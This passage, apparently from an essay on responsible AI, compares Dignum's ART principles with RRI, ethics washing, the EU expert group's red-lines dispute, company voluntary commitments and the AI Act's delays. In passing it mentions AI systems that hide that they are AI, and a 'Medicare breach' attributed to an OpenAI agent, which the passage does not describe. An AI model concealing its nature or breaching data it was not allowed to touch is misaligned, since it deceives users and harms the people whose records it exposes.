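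Dignum does not separate two forms of question zero, whether to use AI for a particular job and whether to build a system at all. A hospital can answer the first quite well, because it knows the job and can compare AI with hiring another nurse. The second is much harder for a company developing a general-purpose model, because its customers will find most of the uses later. The company cannot give a single answer to "Why?" at that stage, which is another case of the Collingridge dilemma.

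It is also unclear who decides. In the slides, question zero is put to developers, researchers and organisations, whose money or careers may well depend on answering yes. Listening to marginalised people does not give them the power to refuse. RRI has a similar weakness. Von Schomberg's definition calls for the parties to be responsive to each other but does not cover what happens if they still disagree. In the balloon project, the review mattered because the research council could delay the test.

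### How others use "responsible AI"

Since Dignum wrote her book, "responsible AI" has become a standard term in industry and research, often with no clear meaning. *Unravelling Responsible AI* (2025), by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, examines how researchers use the term through an umbrella review, a review of existing reviews. They searched four databases for work published between 2013 and May 2024 and found 555 papers after removing duplicates. After screening titles, abstracts and then text, they kept 12 reviews, on subjects from dentistry and auditing to human rights.

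Five of the 12 gave no specific definition or explanation of responsible AI, though all of them assumed readers would know what it involved. The others used "responsible" to mean accountability, a company's commitment to society, or the careful use of AI by members of the public. The last sense is quite far from Dignum's, since it can shift responsibility from the organisation that released a system to the person using it. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues also noticed a contradiction, in that frameworks for responsible AI kept multiplying while researchers kept asking for ones that people could put into practice.

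Twelve reviews are a small sample, and a field's reviews may be vaguer than its best original work. Still, the result supports Dignum's admission that people use the label for quite different things.

Reyes-Cruz and colleagues treat RRI as the general framework for all research and innovation, and responsible AI as its application to the particular problems of AI. This view comes from their discussion of earlier work, not from the 12 reviews. It is about half right as a description of Dignum's work. Question zero and her remarks on participation fit it well. But the demand that a particular organisation explain a particular decision to the person it affected does not come from RRI, and most of the ART principles concern demands of that kind.

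### RRI in European research funding

RRI gained wide formal support in the 2010s. From 2014 it was a cross-cutting issue in Horizon 2020, supposed to apply throughout the programme and not only to projects about science and society. Funders in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway set up their own programmes, and China included responsible innovation in its thirteenth five-year plan.

Only about €460 million of Horizon 2020's roughly €77 billion budget, or 0.6%, went to "Science with and for Society", the part of the programme that paid for much of the work on RRI itself. This would not have mattered if the other projects had taken up the idea. But Novitzky and colleagues (2020) found in *Improve Alignment of Research Policy and Societal Values*, an article in *Science*, that Horizon 2020 had not consistently integrated elements such as ethics, open access and public engagement. Several of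 them worked on a project that the Commission had funded to promote RRI, so they had little reason to understate RRI's success.

One cause was probably that researchers did not know what RRI required of them. *Taking moral responsibility seriously to foster Responsible Research and Innovation* compares RRI with ethics review, the long-established check on matters such as consent. Scientists had made ethics review part of their work, but RRI remained "more enigmatic". Another EU-funded project, Res-AGorA, monitored RRI in 16 European countries and consulted more than 100 experts and stakeholders. Its members deliberately left the content of responsibility open, reasoning that people in a pluralistic society will always dispute it. Instead, they produced a guide and a workshop method to help people negotiate their own understanding (Bryndum, Lang and colleagues, 2016, *The Res-AGorA Co-construction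 Method*). This is a fair response to disagreement, but it gives little help to an official who has to judge whether a project was responsible.

Researchers have not settled the matter since. *Responsible innovation scholarship* (Fisher, Smolka and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten years of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, covering just over 300 articles. It lists a sample of more than 60 related concepts and approaches in those articles, ranging from care ethics to "slow innovation". Fisher, Smolka and their colleagues, who help to run the journal, regard this variety as a strength. It may be one for research, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to know whether it has complied.

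Horizon Europe, the programme that followed in 2021, kept some of RRI's substance. Von Schomberg and Hankins had pointed to open collaboration and the joint design of research agendas in the Commission's proposal as features of responsible innovation. But the Commission ended "Science with and for Society" as a separate part of the programme, and RRI became less prominent. Advocates were still arguing for it at the end of 2025. *Advancing Open, Responsible Research and Innovation* (2025), a working paper from Aachen, recommends an "open" version of RRI for the next programme, due to run from 2028 to 2034.

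### Companies that do not need a grant

If RRI had trouble taking hold where the Commission funded research, it should have more trouble where the money is private. The British research council could delay the balloon test because it was funding the project. A company that trains an AI model with its investors' money does not apply to a research council, and no panel reviews its plans unless the company invites one.

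Supporters can fairly reply that they never meant RRI only for universities. Von Schomberg's definition includes innovators and "marketable products", and he and Hankins write that industry has become increasingly responsive to society's values. Their handbook includes an interview with DSM, a Dutch nutrition and health company. But one willing company shows only that responsible innovation is possible in business. A firm has to sell what it makes, so it loses far more than a university department does when a public consultation concludes that a product shouldn't be built. Asveld and colleagues' collection has a chapter on the challenges of involving stakeholders in a corporate setting.

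*Responsible innovation ecosystems* (Stahl, 2022) is the most developed attempt to extend RRI to AI companies. Stahl accepts that discussion of RRI has centred on publicly funded research, and proposes applying RRI to the whole "innovation ecosystem", the network of companies, universities, public bodies and others that compete and cooperate around a technology. Researchers who study such networks have mostly ignored ethics. When Stahl searched a large database for "innovation ecosystem", he found 1,258 publications, and nine remained after he added "ethic". He concedes that this is not strict proof, and the search covers what scholars write, not how companies behave.

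The approach has merit because no AI company works alone. It hires people trained at universities, buys data and computing power from others, and sells to customers who can set conditions. A public hospital can refuse a diagnostic system unless the supplier has involved patients in designing it. Such pressure probably works best on small suppliers with a few large public customers. Stahl notes that ecosystems often form around one central company or platform. That company has the least need to listen, since the others depend on it. He also points out that societies can decide which ecosystems to support and which to let die, but withdrawing public support may not be enough when a technology has ample private money.

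Dignum's principles avoid part of this problem. They apply to anyone who develops or uses an AI system, whoever paid for it, so a company cannot say they were meant for somebody else. But they are no more enforceable than RRI, and arguably less so, since a research funder can withhold a grant. A company that needs neither grants nor public customers will follow either approach only if it chooses to. In her 2025 slides, Dignum presents regulation as an incentive for responsible innovation.

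## The case for binding rules and Dignum's answer

A privately funded company can ignore both RRI and the ART principles. Critics of AI ethics conclude that only binding rules, meaning legal duties that an authority can enforce with penalties or prohibitions, will reliably change what such companies do. Their argument has three premises:

1. Companies' commercial interests sometimes conflict with ethical principles.
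2. Where they conflict, principles without sanctions do not change what companies do.
3. Talk about ethics delays the laws that would.

In 2019, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt explained the conflict of interests by comparing AI developers with doctors. Doctors share an aim with their patients and owe them legal duties of care, while most AI developers work for companies that answer to shareholders. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner 2018) describes a conference where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept emphasising how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind then faced a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, which the team member blamed on the British government. Wagner concludes that ethics is becoming the new form of industry self-regulation.

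However, Taylor and Dencik's *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), which drew on interviews with activists, scholars and people in industry, found considerable variation in how firms use ethics. This does not refute the critics, who need only show that conflicts sometimes occur, but it counts against treating every company's ethics team as a façade.

The demand for sanctions also came from inside the expert group. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called for binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate rules in slides for a European Parliament event. In the same slides, Metzinger (2019) defined "ethics washing" as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This definition depends on intent, which outsiders can rarely prove. A company may fund an ethics institute sincerely and still benefit if legislators wait for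 the institute's findings, so it is easier to test whether ethical debates delay law than whether anyone intended them to.

Some critics go further and dismiss ethics altogether. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies use the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation. But she thinks "ethics bashing" is also a mistake, because it reduces moral philosophy to companies' ethics boards and self-governance schemes and then rejects them all. Bietti treats ethics as a way of inquiring into what is right, which people need to judge proposed laws as much as company charters. Her reply does not refute the three premises, but it shows that the critics cannot do without ethics, since "this use of AI ought to be illegal" is itself an ethical claim. Gijs van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, is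 more critical of the discipline. He thinks its usual focus on principles, dilemmas and theory may be part of the problem.

Neither Wagner nor Metzinger dismisses ethics. When the university magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) asked Metzinger whether Europe was wrong to insist on ethical standards, he answered that the basic idea was exactly right. Wagner sets six conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously: early and regular participation by everyone concerned, independent outside oversight, transparent decision-making, a stable and justified list of standards, a guarantee that ethics does not replace fundamental rights, and a clear statement of what happens when the framework and the law conflict. Dignum's work does fairly well on participation and transparency, but the ART principles do not provide for independent oversight, a gap that Bovens's account of accountability also exposes.

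### The red-lines dispute

The expert group's own work became the best-known case of alleged ethics washing. Klöver and Fanta report Metzinger's account in *No red lines*. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Many industry members then pressed the group to delete the expression "red lines" and the word "non-negotiable", and neither appears in the final guidelines.

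The published texts support Metzinger's account of the result. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had softened the heading before the public consultation: its December 2018 draft already listed these areas under "Critical concerns raised by AI", and added that members "did not reach agreement" on how far the areas raised concerns. The draft placed the concerns in its chapter on ethical principles. According to *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the final version moved them to the end, as examples alongside the opportunities AI offers.

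Metzinger acknowledges in his slides that the final guidelines include a rule against systems with no ethically acceptable trade-off. But under that rule, the organisation that wants to build a system judges case by case whether the trade-off is acceptable, whereas a red line would have settled the matter in advance.

The texts cannot show who was responsible for the change. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, also blamed industry, and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE as the person who made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Bergmann, an industry employee, helped write the red lines, which lends some support to Smuha's denial that members split by employer. Metzinger and Pachl had both lost the argument, but they are probably right that most of the pressure came from industry, because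 they gave the same account despite their different backgrounds.

Klöver and Fanta report that pressure on the text also came from Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if a passage on long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness and superintelligence, stayed in. The group reduced the passage to a footnote. This dispute was separate from the one over the red lines and is not evidence of Dignum's view of them.

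Dignum does not appear to have answered Metzinger in public, and the April 2019 press release from her alliance, ALLAI, does not mention red lines. Her position became clearer in June, when the expert group published its policy recommendations. In ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, the founders say they are proud to have contributed and list 15 of the most eye-catching proposals. The first is a ban on scoring people on a mass scale with AI, the fourth is "Define red lines", and the list also includes new regulation graded by risk. So within three months of the guidelines, Dignum was publicly supporting both prohibitions and binding rules.

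Dignum and Metzinger agree on more than their dispute suggests. In extracts from his April article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. Dignum likewise argues that only humans can be responsible. Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, though "a compromise of which I am not proud".

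### Do codes and promises change conduct?

Experiments can partly test the claim that principles without sanctions do not change conduct. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and read 11 short stories about dilemmas at work, such as how much user data to collect. For each story, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

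McNamara and colleagues told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of the code. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11 stories, for either students or professionals.

This experiment is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks, because it was small enough to miss a moderate effect. In the story about user data, for example, 15 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose the first option (31%), compared with 22 of the 56 who did not see it (39%), and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company. Participants reported what they would do, with no salary or deadline at stake, so the experiment did not test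 the conflict of interests that the critics have in mind. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect.

A story about software that evades a test resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pass emissions inspections and pollute the rest of the time. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while the other students were more willing (p = 0.013). Perhaps a real case, with its consequences, teaches developers more than a list of principles does, which would support Yorke-Smith's wish for case studies in Dignum's book. However, students who follow such news may simply care more about ethics.

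For companies, the best evidence comes from the eight voluntary commitments that 16 of them made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

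The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year later than the first group. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model, and eleven companies scored zero on this commitment. The abstract gives its average as 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.

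The pattern is roughly what the critics would predict. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real power or resources, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

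A zero, however, means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reason to keep the details secret. The high scores are just as hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues observe that there is little evidence comparing voluntary with mandatory rules for AI. The claim that unenforced principles never change conduct is therefore unproven. There is good support for the weaker claim that outsiders cannot rely on such principles, because they often cannot find out whether a company has kept them.

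### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Groups that welcomed the guidelines in April 2019 disagreed about what should come next. DIGITALEUROPE favoured piloting them, while the digital rights organisation Access Now urged the Commission to lay down red lines. Metzinger, quoted in Haggstrom (2019), *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, accused industry of using ethical debates "to buy time". Later that year, a law journal published an article by Molavi Vasse'i (2019), *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, subtitled "A Procrastination of Effective Law Enforcement".

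According to Klöver and Fanta, the expert group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would not be ready in time. This caused a delay of a few months. In February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper, a document setting out options for legislation. Coeckelbergh and Metzinger wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the White Paper disappointed many members of the group. The Commission proposed a law in April 2021, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

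The guidelines fed into that law. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, recalls the group's seven principles and encourages developers to apply them, while describing them as non-binding. The red lines fared better in the Act than in the guidelines:

| Proposed red line | Draft guidelines (2018) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | A danger to freedom and autonomy; people should ideally be able to opt out | Prohibited where it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
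| Identification by face recognition | "Strong concerns" unless the law or core values clearly justify it | Real-time use by police in public places prohibited, with exceptions |
| AI systems that hide what they are | Developers should make sure people know | Duty to tell people, with exceptions |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Support for a common, legally binding European position | Military systems excluded |

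Two of the four became qualified prohibitions, which took effect in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines. Nobody can know whether the Commission would have legislated sooner without the expert group. But any company that supported the guidelines to prevent a law did not succeed.

Companies also had more direct ways to influence the law. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Byte by byte* (2023), analysed internal documents and lobbying data, and concluded that technology firms had used privileged access to keep requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, largely out of the Act. That conclusion was slightly premature, because negotiators agreed a month later to include duties for such models. Even so, the lobbying shows that the conflict of interests remains when politicians turn from principles to law.

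The clearest delay came after the Act passed. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready. Ethics talk can hardly explain this delay, since legislators had already chosen binding rules. The same amendment also tightened the law by banning AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026.

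### Dignum on regulation, 2019 to 2026

Dignum never offered ethics as a substitute for law, but in her 2019 book she does not choose among regulation, certification and codes of conduct. This leaves the critics' main question open, because a company can adopt a code of conduct to avoid regulation and certification.

Dignum was more specific in *Future-proofing AI*, an article The Progressive Post published in June 2023, the day after the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act. She asked for concrete solutions and "not just nice words" about principles. She argued that developers should have to meet technical requirements on transparency and explainability before they release a system, that auditors should examine the organisations that use it, and that users should perhaps have to prove their expertise. She compared this to testing medicines before sale and requiring drivers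 to have a licence. These are binding rules in the critics' sense, and the audits would provide the outside check that the ART principles lack.

She also pointed out that a wrong automated decision can harm someone whether it comes from a sophisticated algorithm or a simple spreadsheet, so a law with a narrow definition of AI could leave that person without help.

In 2025 Dignum, Petter Ericson and Jason Tucker called for regulation of chatbots that people use as therapists. The comparison with medicines extends naturally to these chatbots, because a distressed user cannot easily judge the quality of the treatment. In *The AI Paradox* (2026), her latest book, Dignum argues that responsible innovation needs regulation, contrary to the common view that the two are opposed.

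An example shows why even a well-meaning company might agree. Suppose two companies sell software for screening job applicants, and each makes €10 million a year. Testing the software for bias costs €1 million. It also delays new versions, so a company that tests when its rival doesn't will lose another €3 million in profit to the rival.

| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | €9 million | €6 million |
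| Company does not test | €13 million | €10 million |

Each company makes €4 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. A code of ethics may persuade a manager to accept the lower profit, but it doesn't change what either choice earns. A legal duty to test makes skipping the tests less profitable than running them if the expected penalty is more than €4 million.

Dignum and her critics still differ over what regulation is mainly for. Metzinger wants it to stop certain uses of AI. Dignum wrote in 2023 that its primary role "at this stage" was to encourage exploration of AI's consequences and of better ways to build it, and she called regulation a stepping stone for innovation. These aims can conflict, for example when a city wants to use facial recognition to identify everyone in a crowd. A better system makes the surveillance more effective, so a critic who objects to the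 surveillance will want it banned.

They also differ over which dangers deserve attention. In the same article, Dignum rejected talk of existential risk and wrote that AI is not out of control, but that "we are losing control" over those who develop and exploit it. Her warning about companies remains sound, but the Medicare breach makes her reassurance about AI harder to accept, even if OpenAI remains responsible for its agent.

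### When the law falls short

Dignum worries that regulation can fail to keep pace with science. She cites a 2021 Commission study of the rules on genetic technology, which found that this lag had caused legal uncertainty and problems with implementation. A similar problem arose during negotiations on the AI Act, when ChatGPT appeared and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models.

Law can also be vague. Under the Act, the provider of a system in a high-risk area can avoid most of the duties by judging that the system only performs a "preparatory task" or something similarly minor. A provider might argue that software summarising case files merely prepares a judge's decision, although a busy judge may rely heavily on the summary. Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional lawyers, criticised legislators for letting companies exempt themselves and warned that authorities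 might lack the resources to check.

Resources matter because a sanction works only if companies expect to face it. The maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the two companies in the example each risk €15 million, an authority would have to catch more than a quarter of offenders and fine them the full amount before testing became the cheaper choice. Volkswagen broke emissions limits that were already binding. Its engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities.

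The critics can accept all this and still prefer law, since courts can apply even a weak law and legislators can strengthen it, while a person injured by a broken promise usually gets nothing. But law depends on people inside companies who keep records, notice problems and know whose job it is to act, and Dignum's chain of responsibility is supposed to put such people in place. Until December 2027, a European bank that uses AI to assess borrowers will not have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. Applicants can still contest an automated refusal, but until then the bank will largely decide for itself how thoroughly to test its system for bias.
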